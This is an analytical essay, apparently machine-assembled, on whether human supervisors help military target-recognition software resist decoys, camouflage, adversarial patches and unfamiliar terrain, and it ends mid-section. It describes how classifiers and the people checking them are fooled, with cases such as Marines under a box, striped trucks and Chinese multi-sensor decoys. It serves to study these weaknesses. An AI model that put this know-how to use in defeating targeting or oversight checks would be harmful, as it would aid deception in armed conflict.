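# Whether human supervisors make target recognition more robust against deception and unfamiliar conditions

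## How target classifiers fail and what a supervisor can add

Automatic target recognition software finds and identifies military objects, such as tanks, missile launchers or warships, in data from cameras, radars and other sensors. Engineers have worked on it for about fifty years. Current systems rely mostly on neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In the American system with the fullest public record, a person still approves each attack.

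Much of the argument over the supervisor's role concerns unusual cases, such as when an opponent hides a real vehicle or builds a fake one, or when a war moves to terrain the software has never processed. Many people think a human check is most valuable in these cases because a person can notice that something is wrong. Others answer that the same tricks fool people, and that someone who sees only what the software passes on often cannot tell an unusual case from a routine one. Both positions depend on how the software fails and what the supervisor sees.

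### From sensor data to a label

A classifier is software that assigns a label, such as "tank" or "truck", to something in sensor data. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) splits target recognition into detection, which locates possible targets in a large image, and classification, which names each one. Many systems do both in one pass, and "classifier" is a convenient word for the whole system.

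To train a target classifier, people first draw boxes around vehicles in a large set of images and label each vehicle. A neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, takes in the pixels and produces a guess. A training procedure compares the guess with the human label and adjusts the numbers so that the next guess is slightly better. Modern War Institute (2026) compares this to a one-year-old who thinks every truck or van is a car until more examples teach finer distinctions. The comparison slightly overstates what the network learns, because nothing in the procedure forces it to use the vehicle rather than the grass behind it if the grass predicts the label.

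After training, the detector turns an image into numerical features, proposes regions that may contain an object, then labels each region and tightens the box around it. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, write the output for an image x as a set:

f(x) = {(bᵢ, cᵢ, sᵢ)}, for i = 1 to N(x)

Here bᵢ is a box, cᵢ a class label, sᵢ a confidence score, and N(x) the number of detections. Operators usually set a threshold and look only at detections that score above it. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that if no proposed region covers a vehicle, the later stages cannot recover it. A missed object also has no confidence score, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). So when the software misses an object, a supervisor who reviews its detections has nothing to check.

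The confidence score itself is easy to over-read. It reflects the probability that the model assigns to its most likely class, as *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) explains, and that need not match how often the model is right. If it does match, so that nine in ten detections with a score of 0.9 are correct, engineers call the model calibrated. A common measure of the mismatch, the expected calibration error, sorts detections into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the share correct:

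ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − mean score in bin b|

where n_b is the number of detections in bin b and N the total. Neural-network detectors turn out to be miscalibrated in familiar and unfamiliar conditions alike, according to the *comprehensive review*. Part of the trouble is that many networks spread their probability over a fixed list of labels. A vehicle that is missing from the list can still receive one of the listed names, sometimes with a high score. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a case is ordinary.

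### Why a high average says little about rare cases

Developers test classifiers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled images kept out of training. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes that a moving sensor collects, and its standard benchmark is MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released MSTAR in the late 1990s. Networks now score about 99% on it.

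In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) set the middle of every MSTAR image to zero, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The training and test images share the same ground, so the network could identify the vehicle from the ground alone.

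A classifier's accuracy can fall sharply in unfamiliar scenes. On a newer and larger benchmark with 40 civilian vehicle types, Shaya's network scored 96.8% on held-out images from its training scenes but 22.8% on new scenes. Removing the background raised accuracy on new scenes to only 30.8%, so misleading backgrounds explain only part of the loss. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, had already warned that results from MSTAR's ideal collection conditions cannot show that target recognition is solved.

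Average accuracy can hide large differences even within one war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran one classifier on vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine and measured accuracies of 81%, 88% and 45%, with a mean of 71%. The classifier was a general-purpose image model without special military training, so the spread matters more than the accuracy levels, which are weak evidence about fielded systems.

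In a related test, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tried eight families of detectors on footage of military vehicles in France and Norway that no public model could have seen in training. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not name the type. The best approached an average precision of 30 out of 100. This measure combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real objects found, across confidence thresholds from strict to lax. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on matching data is still crucial.

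A high accuracy score can hide total failure against deception. If one case in a hundred involves deception, a classifier that gets all of those cases wrong can still score 99%.

### Five sources of error

An adversarial input is a pattern or object designed to make a classifier err, often one that would not mislead a person. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at altitudes of up to 400 feet. In a digital trial, the patches cut detection to nearly zero for all three models, but they were less effective on the real Jeep. At 100 feet, two of the models marked the Jeep as two separate objects. At higher altitudes, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect vanished. The researchers also had complete knowledge of the models, which an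 enemy would rarely have. A person watching the same video would presumably see a Jeep with posters on it, so a human check seems more likely to help with adversarial inputs than with any other source of error.

Camouflage covers the measures that make a real target hard to detect or recognise. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over the vehicle types, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on real photographs of camouflaged ones. Branches and netting lowered the score most. The vehicles were mostly still clearly visible in these close-up pictures, but the detector had difficulty telling one type from another. Adding training images with artificial camouflage raised the score to 69.9.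 These results don't show how well people would do with the same photographs.

A classifier fooled by a decoy may be doing just what its training rewarded. A decoy is a false target, such as an inflatable tank, that someone builds so that an enemy will detect it and mistake it for a real one. Its outline and barrel match the training examples labelled "tank", so the software labels it a tank. Zhang and colleagues distinguish hiding, which produces misses, from decoys, which produce false alarms. In their scenario, the false alarms also use up the time of the people who review detections, until the defender has to ignore the software. The study tested only hiding, so the scenario's claim about decoys remains a plausible conjecture.

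Target classifiers often fail without any deception because they meet novel conditions, meaning terrain, weather, equipment or behaviour that differs from what they trained on. The clearest example is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the programme, told The Wire China that algorithms which had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine they failed on objects in snow and could not pick out tanks whose turrets had blown off. New satellite images and retraining brought the scores back up, but that took time, which may not be available in the opening days of a war. Civilian detectors have the same problem. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak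 Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that vehicle detectors trained in one region do poorly in others.

Partial retraining can also reduce accuracy on the vehicle types it leaves out. Shaya gave a network training images at the test radar angle for most vehicle types but withheld them for a few. At the largest gap between training and test angles, accuracy on those few types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had such images. The network mostly labelled them as one of the well-covered types. This suggests that retraining on new images of only an enemy's common vehicles might make the rare ones harder to recognise.

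Some errors lie outside the image, in outdated or false information about a place. The classifier can correctly label a building as a building even though the record of who uses it is years old or an informant has lied about it. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, among other failures, for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Better image recognition does not remove this kind of error, and a second look at the same picture may not either.

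The categories overlap in practice. A burnt-out tank on a roadside works much like a decoy, though it is not meant to deceive, and a net over a vehicle in an unfamiliar forest is both camouflage and a novel condition. The distinction is still useful because each source of error leaves different evidence for a person to find.

### What the supervisor sees

A supervisor is a person who can approve, reject or stop an engagement that the classifier proposes. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early, simple version from a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. Software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers looked and agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

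By 2026 that loop had become the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and every US combatant command uses. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the sequence. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review the labels. A user then selects a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes an official demonstration in which moving a detection into the targeting process takes "left click, right click, left click". Language models came later. Defense One (2026) described Claude, the model in Maven at the time, as a sophisticated interface that did not itself recommend targets.

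How much a supervisor can catch depends on which part of this material they see. With the raw video, a person can check the object's surroundings, zoom in and wait, which is enough to expose a printed patch and perhaps a dummy tank with no tracks leading up to it. They also have some chance of spotting a vehicle that the software missed. However, in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) recounts a case from Manson's book in which an algorithm used in an early Maven raid detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

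Access to the full radar image does little to help a supervisor who has not been trained to read it. Telling vehicles apart in radar images takes a well-trained and experienced eye, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), and Zhang and colleagues doubt that a layperson could do it at all.

A supervisor who sees only a cropped image with a label cannot check the surroundings for clues such as missing tracks, neighbouring vehicles or a road that goes nowhere. The label also supplies an answer before the supervisor has formed a view. An icon on a map is the poorest display, since it lets the supervisor notice that a target is at a hospital or among friendly troops, but not that a tank is made of rubber. None of these displays corrects an old record of what a building is. For that, the supervisor needs the date of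 the record or an independent second source.

Some current designs give a supervisor little chance to add any of this. Rozouvan's *Special Report*, written for the defence publisher Janes in May 2026, describes trials in which a soldier approved targeting information over a phone or tablet link. Palantir's representatives also gave an example in which the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot confirms the engagement by releasing the missile. A person approves in both cases, but what that person can catch depends on what the device or cockpit displays and how long they have to look.

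Supervisors have little time to check targets. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that people always make the final decision to engage. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that adding language models to Maven raised the number of targets it can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. That rate averages one target every 17 seconds, and although many people share the load, the same staff would have to make many more checks. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the same worry at a Washington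 hearing in September.

With some weapons, a supervisor can check the target only before the final phase of the attack. Certain small drones in Ukraine lock onto a target by computer vision and complete the strike even when jamming disrupts the operator's control, according to *Army Leaders Embrace AI for Command Decisions as Pentagon Accelerates Technology Race* (2025). An operator who begins to doubt the target after losing the link cannot stop the strike.

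Speed matters partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. One officer in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm, "Accept. Accept. Accept.", which Kraus quotes as a sign of how small the human part can become. The quotation does not establish bias, because fast acceptance was the right response if the detections were correct, and the officer may have had good reason to trust them. Showing bias would require a record of whether the officer accepted wrong detections just as readily. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, says in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that analysts must know when to question a recommendation. That is harder than operating the software, for which the U.S. Army was developing an eight-hour standard course in 2026.

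### Counting what a supervisor adds

A supervisor can help by correcting the classifier's errors and can do harm by rejecting outputs that were right. The catch rate is the share of the classifier's errors that the supervisor corrects. A wrongful override is a rejection of a correct output. The supervisor's contribution is the difference:

contribution = (errors × catch rate) − (correct outputs × wrongful override rate)

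A supervisor's net effect is easy to misjudge because the rate of catching errors applies to far fewer outputs than the rate of wrongly overriding correct ones. In an invented example, a classifier produces 10,000 detections, of which 100 involve deception. It errs on 60 of those 100 and on 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198, so it makes 258 errors and 9,742 correct outputs. The supervisor catches 30% of the 198 ordinary errors, or about 59, and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs, or about 97. Before counting any deception errors the supervisor catches, this is a net increase of about 38 errors.

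To offset that deficit of 38, the supervisor must catch about 63% of the 60 deceptive errors. Below that rate, the supervisor increases the total number of errors. Considering only the deceptive cases, the classifier gets just 40 right, so overriding 1% of those correct answers adds 0.4 errors on average, and any catch rate above 0.7% reduces errors overall within this group.

| Catch rate on deceptive cases | Errors in the 100 deceptive cases | Errors in all 10,000 |
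|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 60 | 258 |
| 0% | 60.4 | 296 |
| 30% | 42.4 | 278 |
| 63% | 22.6 | 258 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 242 |

At a 30% catch rate, the supervisor removes almost a third of the errors that deception causes but still makes the system less accurate overall. Human review can therefore make a system more robust against deception while lowering its overall accuracy, so a study that measures only one of these effects does not establish the other.

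The result is sensitive to the override rate, which gets much less attention than the catch rate. If the supervisor wrongly overrides fewer than about 0.6% of correct outputs, review lowers total errors even if it catches no deception. Above about 1.2%, review raises total errors even if it catches every deceptive case. An experiment with a few dozen images per person is unlikely to measure the override rate precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

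The weight given to each kind of error also matters. A wrongful override may let a real launcher escape, while an uncaught error may kill civilians or waste a scarce missile on a dummy. If supervisors catch 30% of errors of every kind, they correct about 77 errors and cause about 97. Review then does more good than harm if an uncaught error is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a wrongful override. Many commanders and most lawyers would put the ratio far higher, though a crew under missile attack might consider a wrongful override the worse error.

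The number of deceptive cases, 100 in the example, is the least certain figure because an opponent decides how often to deceive and will do it more if it works. Suppose that deception rises to 1,000 of the 10,000 detections while every other rate stays the same. The classifier now makes 600 errors on deceptive cases, and the catch rate that the supervisor needs in order to lower total errors drops from 63% to about 6%. A supervisor who seems to add more errors than they prevent in peacetime trials, where few targets are fakes, could therefore reduce total errors against an enemy who has learned how to fool the software, provided that the catch rate doesn't fall too far when there are many more fakes.

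## The case that people catch what classifiers miss

Supporters of human review expect supervisors to be most useful in the situations where classifiers perform worst. David Danks, a professor of philosophy and psychology, made this argument briefly in an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Researchers have made image software label a turtle as a rifle by changing some pixels, and a few pieces of tape can make driving software speed through a stop sign. Such attacks typically don't affect people, who would still see a turtle and a stop sign, so Danks recommends keeping a person in or on the loop. A person in the loop approves each engagement, while a person on the loop watches and can stop one.

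Attackers have to calculate the pixel changes or put the tape in the right place, so most civilian software may never face these attacks. Danks thinks militaries cannot count on that. Their opponents have the time and the motive, and commanders most want to send machines into places that are too dangerous for soldiers, where the enemy also has the most control over what a sensor detects. It is also hard to predict which inputs will cause a failure or what the software will do when it fails, so engineers can't simply list the failures in advance and fix them. This makes a person who can recognise a turtle without such a list valuable.

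The essay cites many demonstrations of attacks on software but no experiment on how well people resist them. Danks adds "hopefully!" to his claim that people will recognise an attack. The claim is plausible for turtles and stop signs, but these are familiar objects seen up close, unlike a vehicle in a grainy drone video.

### The supervisor as a fail-safe

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, makes a broader argument that also covers unfamiliar conditions. *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (Scharre, 2015) centers on the contrast between machine intelligence, which is "brittle", and human intelligence, which copes better with change. A brittle system works well in the conditions it was built for and can fail badly outside them. Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea for How We Can Avoid a Robopocalypse* repeats one of Scharre's everyday examples, an alarm clock set to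 p.m. instead of a.m. The clock rings at the time set, whereas a hotel receptionist asked for a 7 p.m. wake-up call before a morning flight would probably check.

Scharre's answer is "centaur warfighting", in which the machine contributes speed and precision while a person oversees it, makes the moral judgements and steps in as a fail-safe when its instructions no longer fit the situation. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, finds that most of the literature and most plans for future operations embrace some kind of human-machine team. Scharre later wrote a report on the risk of accidents with autonomous weapons, and Gizmodo summed up his solution as always keeping humans in the loop.

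A supervisor who spots a decoy can prevent more than one wasted strike. Every copy of a weapon may run the same software, so a decoy that fools one copy can fool the others until somebody notices. Suppose an enemy uses one design of decoy 100 times, the classifier accepts it every time, and each supervisor has a 30% chance of recognizing it. If supervisors work in isolation, about 70 decoys still draw fire. If the first supervisor to recognize the decoy can warn all the others, the expected number of wasted strikes falls to (1 − 0.3) / 0.3, or about 2.3.

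That is probably the best case for human review, but it holds only if the strikes come one after another, the warning arrives before the next strike, and supervisors differ in what they notice. Having many supervisors doesn't help if the decoy is good enough to fool them all.

American policy also treats the operator as one safeguard among others. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its definition of failure lists decoys, spoofing, unanticipated battlefield situations and human error as possible causes. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended, it must break off or get more input from an operator before continuing. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt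 from the senior review that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons.

However, the directive does not require a person to approve every attack, and it allows autonomous weapons that pass review. It also requires the AI itself to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, so its drafters did not leave that job to the operator. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. In a letter about the rewrite, US Senator Gallego (2026) warns that an adversary might deliberately manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident that makes the United States lose access to foreign bases. Such an adversary would want the weapon to hit the wrong thing, which is the kind of error a supervisor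 has a chance to stop.

### Tricks that look absurd to people

The first reason to expect people to catch these errors is that they recognise objects differently from networks. A network can rely on patterns that have nothing to do with a vehicle's shape, as Shaya's MSTAR test showed, and an attacker can disturb those patterns without changing the rest of the picture. A person recognises a truck by its overall shape, by parts such as the cab and wheels in their usual places, and by knowing what trucks are for. The attack leaves all of that intact, so the person still sees a truck. They also see something odd on it, and may wonder why anyone put it there. Perception experiments, including those on images that fool only networks, can test how far people and networks differ in this way.

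Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* contains the best-known military example. It comes from Squad X, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aimed to make artificial intelligence "a true partner" for infantry (DARPA, 2019). Engineers wanted a robot with a camera to detect approaching people. Marines walked around it while it gathered data, and the engineers spent six days training the algorithm, according to PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023).

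PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot* reports that the engineers then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, who managed the programme, told Scharre that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Another held branches and pretended to be a tree, according to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*.

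HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* describes the algorithm as having learned to detect people walking, which is probably why it failed. A somersaulting Marine has the wrong outline and movement, and a Marine in a box has hardly any human outline. The Marines had spent a few days around the robot and worked out how to beat it within a day, without the inside knowledge of a model that Zhang and colleagues used to design their patches.

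The story is good evidence that detectors can be brittle and weaker evidence that supervisors fix the problem. It rests on Root's recollection of one trial of an experimental system, and the published accounts describe no human guard watching the same video for comparison. A guard would almost certainly have noticed a box that giggled as it crossed a road. It is less clear that a guard would have noticed the Marine with the branches, since soldiers have long used foliage to hide from people.

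### Knowledge from outside the image

The argument from shape and parts fails against a good decoy because its builders copy both. For decoys, defenders of human review rely on what a person knows about the situation. A supervisor may know that a launcher of this type never travels alone, that the bridge on the only road to the site is down, or that friendly troops passed the spot an hour ago and reported it empty. Scharre calls the general ability to use such knowledge "common sense". The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false.

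Simple probability shows why this knowledge can matter more than a better classifier. Suppose an inflatable launcher looks exactly like a real one to the sensor. No amount of image analysis can separate them, so only other evidence can change the odds:

odds that it is real, after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if real) / P(evidence if decoy)

In a hypothetical case, the enemy has 20 real launchers and 20 perfect decoys in the area, so the odds that any one of them is real start at 1 to 1. The supervisor knows that one of the 40 has not moved for three days. If one in ten real launchers stays put that long, compared with nine in ten decoys, the odds that it is real fall to 1 to 9, a 10% chance. The picture has not changed, and the classifier's confidence score may still be 0.95.

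The enemy can respond by moving the decoys, but that takes crews and trucks and makes each decoy more expensive. Engineers can also feed the record of movements into the software. Supervisors therefore have the greatest advantage when they know something that nobody thought to put in a database, such as what a patrol told them that morning. They lose this advantage if they work far from the area and know only what the database contains. A false belief about a place can also lead a supervisor to reject a correct label or approve a wrong one.

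### Fooling two observers at once

Even if people are fairly easy to deceive, an enemy who has to deceive both a person and a classifier may have a harder task than one who has to deceive only the classifier. For a decoy to draw fire, the classifier must propose it and the supervisor must approve it:

P(both fooled) = P(classifier fooled) × P(person fooled, given that the classifier was)

If decoys fool the classifier 60% of the time and the person 30% of the time, and the two fail independently, decoys fool both only 18% of the time. The gain shrinks if they tend to fail on the same cases. At worst, every decoy that fools the person also fools the classifier, and both are fooled 30% of the time. That is still half the classifier's rate, because people are harder to fool in this example. The supervisor would add nothing if decoys fooled people as often as the classifier and in the same cases.

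Pairing a person with a classifier offers the most hope against deception if hiding from one makes a target easier for the other to recognise. The zebra-striped trucks that appeared in Russian-held Ukraine in 2026 may be an example. RFE/RL reported that Russian forces were painting military vehicles with vivid stripes, which experts took as an attempt to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones that were hunting trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The stripes cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres, according to The War Zone (2026). A person can presumably spot a striped truck on a highway more easily than a plain green one.

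Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explains in Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the training images. He expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because engineers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. Until they do, a human pilot can recognize the vehicles that the classifier misses, and Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that people still fly battlefield drones remotely. How well the paint works is uncertain. According to an expert comment from RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), it depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drone also has a thermal camera.

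Russia had already tried something similar with aircraft. A satellite photograph from August 2023, published in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, shows a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. A year later, DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of aircraft at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle. Some missiles compare their camera image with a stored image of the target, and anything that breaks up the target's outline can spoil the match. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggests that the dark paint on some ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet serves the same purpose.

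Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings many computer vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". This is an American official's interpretation of a Russian tactic, and Business Insider notes that some observers had thought the tyres were shields. According to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, nobody knows whether the tyres have ever saved a bomber. Human analysts who looked at the satellite pictures still recognised both the bombers and the tyres. They were helped by knowing that the site was a bomber base, which is again information from outside the image.

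The tyres, the stripes and the cardboard box all hide a real target, which weakens them as arguments for supervision. If the supervisor reviews only what the classifier detects, a hidden vehicle escapes when either of them fails to recognise it, whereas a decoy has to fool both. With the same figures as before, the classifier finds 40% of the vehicles and the supervisor confirms 70% of those, so 28% come under attack and 72% escape, compared with 60% without a supervisor.

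Hiding becomes the harder task only if the person also watches the original video, as a drone pilot does. A missile with an image-matching seeker does not allow this unless it sends its pictures back to someone who can still redirect it. This is true even if the person who approved the launch recognised the bomber.

### What happens when people cannot look

Danks limits the recommendation to systems in which a person can take a direct part, and spends much of the essay on systems in which nobody can. Surveillance software, for example, sorts far more data than people could examine and passes on a summary. Nuclear warning is the extreme case. Even if no government ever lets an AI decide on a launch, software may filter the worldwide sensor data that the decision-makers rely on. They are still in the loop, but an attack on the software can distort their view of the situation before they deliberate.

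One reply to the problem of volume is that people need to review only the attacks that the software proposes. Manson's figure for Maven was 5,000 targets a day. Spending five minutes on each would take about 417 hours, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts. A large military could assign that many people, so for planned strikes the problem is partly a staffing decision. These reviewers could catch decoys and wrong labels, but not hidden vehicles that the software never detects.

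To save memory and processing, some sensors do the first stage of analysis themselves and pass on only what seems unusual, so the original picture may no longer exist for a supervisor to check. Danks considers requiring software to supply evidence for its conclusions in enough detail to expose an attack. The objection is that allowing only explainable models rules out others that might perform better.

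American policy accepts some of that drawback, at least on paper. The U.S. Department of Defense directive calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Liang reports that a draft defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026, would go further by requiring adequate monitoring data for the people in control and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. However, a supervisor may not need a full explanation. They need only the picture to see that an object labelled a rifle is a turtle, and sending one picture with each proposed target would not restrict the model.

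The shortage of time is harder to answer. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum for review time, arguing that an operator without at least a few seconds to think can end up approving targets without scrutiny. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. A few seconds might be enough to notice a printed patch or a striped truck, but not to check who uses a building. The group also describes adversarial vulnerability as an "upstream" design problem that suppliers should test for and document before they win a contract.

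Even a few seconds may be too long when missiles are incoming. The directive allows for this by exempting some weapons from senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, target only equipment and let an operator stop them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre discusses the possibility that all combat might one day move too fast for people. He argues that people must keep control anyway because nobody knows how to limit or end a war fought at superhuman speed. That is a serious reason to keep people in charge, but it doesn't depend on their ability to catch decoys.

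Sparrow and Henschke doubt that humans will stay in charge of the human-machine teams Scharre calls centaurs. They expect future teams to be more like minotaurs, in which machines direct people. Something close to this can happen unplanned if software chooses which targets a supervisor sees, in what order and for how long. The supervisor then learns about the battlefield mainly through the classifier they are supposed to check, so an enemy who fools the classifier can more easily fool the supervisor too.

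## The case that people are deceived too and do not notice unusual cases

Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, examined 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception that opened a war, campaign or major battle between 1914 and 1968, and concluded that the deceiver almost always succeeds, even against a victim who is good at deceiving others. Britain ran some of the most elaborate deceptions of the Second World War, yet a flimsy German campaign kept it expecting an invasion for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled the plan. If skilled deceivers can be fooled, a supervisor who reviews targets all day may well be fooled too.

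### Deception works on what people already expect

An attacker with just one sensible plan can surprise the enemy only if the enemy overlooks it. Whaley advises having at least two plausible plans, letting signs of both leak out, and making the false one fit the enemy's past experience better than the true one. The aim is to make the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Confusing the enemy is second best, because a confused commander hesitates or guards against everything.

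Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, drew on laboratory experiments to argue that people need more and clearer information to recognise something they don't expect than something they do. Once they have an impression, they fit new evidence to it. Deceivers therefore do best by reinforcing a belief that the victim already holds. By Heuer's account of Whaley's data, deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where it was tried, 79% of the cases exploited the victim's preconceptions, and some warning was available in every case.

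Whaley also found ten cases in which detailed plans for an attack reached the enemy beforehand. Five of the plans were genuine and five were forged. The recipients believed all five forgeries and rejected four of the genuine plans, so they judged one of the ten correctly, compared with about five expected from random guessing.

Ten cases is a small number, and historians are more likely to write about a deception that worked than about one that nobody noticed. Also, the victims were general staffs guessing at an enemy's intentions, often over weeks, which is a different task from deciding whether one object is a tank. The figures don't measure how often supervisors would fall for decoys.

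The mechanism applies to target recognition more readily than the percentages do. A crew that sets up a dummy launcher will put it where launchers normally go, perhaps at the edge of a wood near a road, with a truck beside it. The supervisor's knowledge of how launchers are used, which defenders of human review count on, then makes the dummy more convincing.

An enemy can also forge information other than the image, such as a radio message. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a night in January 2025 when nobody at a Ukrainian command post in Pokrovsk knew which side held a certain trench. Knowing that Russian forces were listening to the radio, Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to look around, apparently with a prisoner. The Russians had checked a doubtful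 report, as a careful supervisor should, and the check gave away their position.

That episode did not involve a classifier. Maurin, who has since founded a company that develops decoys, argues that armies should now aim deception at the whole automated chain as well as at the enemy commander. Maurin says the effect on classifiers is a proposal and has not been seen in battle.

### Seeing the battlefield through the machine

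A supervisor who relies on a machine's display can be misled by the machine's mistakes. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it; in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator depends mostly on a computer to know what is in the sky. In one of the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An Army board later found enough evidence that the engagement could have been stopped after launch. Hawley considers that hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had fired on an aircraft.

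Once people accept a piece of information, they also tend to forget how uncertain it was. Heuer cites experiments in which people made a yes-or-no decision about whether to trust a source, then reasoned as though a source they trusted were always right. Suppose a strike depends on three judgements, each 80% likely to be right: that an object is a launcher, that it is in working order and that the building beside it is empty. If the errors are independent, all three judgements are right only 51% of the time. A supervisor who has accepted them one by one may be far more confident than that.

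People can keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false. In one experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received feedback unrelated to their performance. After the researchers explained this, many still thought they were good or bad at the task, in line with the false feedback. In another experiment, people who first saw a blurred picture had more trouble recognising it when it became clearer. A drone operator often sees a target blurred at first and then more clearly, and the classifier may have labelled it while the image was still blurred.

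The Chinese military is preparing to exploit an enemy's dependence on AI-assisted targeting. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a night exercise in the Gobi Desert in which the Blue side seemed to wipe out the Red side's artillery. Red had set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units, which deceived Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Firing revealed Blue's positions, and Blue had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. The published account does not describe what Blue's officers checked before they fired, so it is better evidence that the whole system failed than that people did.

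Comparing several sensors should help supervisors spot decoys, since a plain inflatable gun has no engine heat. But according to Defense One, Chinese planners want to defeat such comparisons with coatings and emitters that copy another vehicle's radar, infrared and visual appearance, as well as its engine vibration. Such a decoy will cost more than a plain inflatable, so supervisors may still catch the cheap ones.

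Engineers could reduce inherited mistakes by giving supervisors the original video. This would do less to reduce the effect of a supervisor's own expectations, and supervisors would still have to decide when to look more closely.

### Knowing when to distrust the machine

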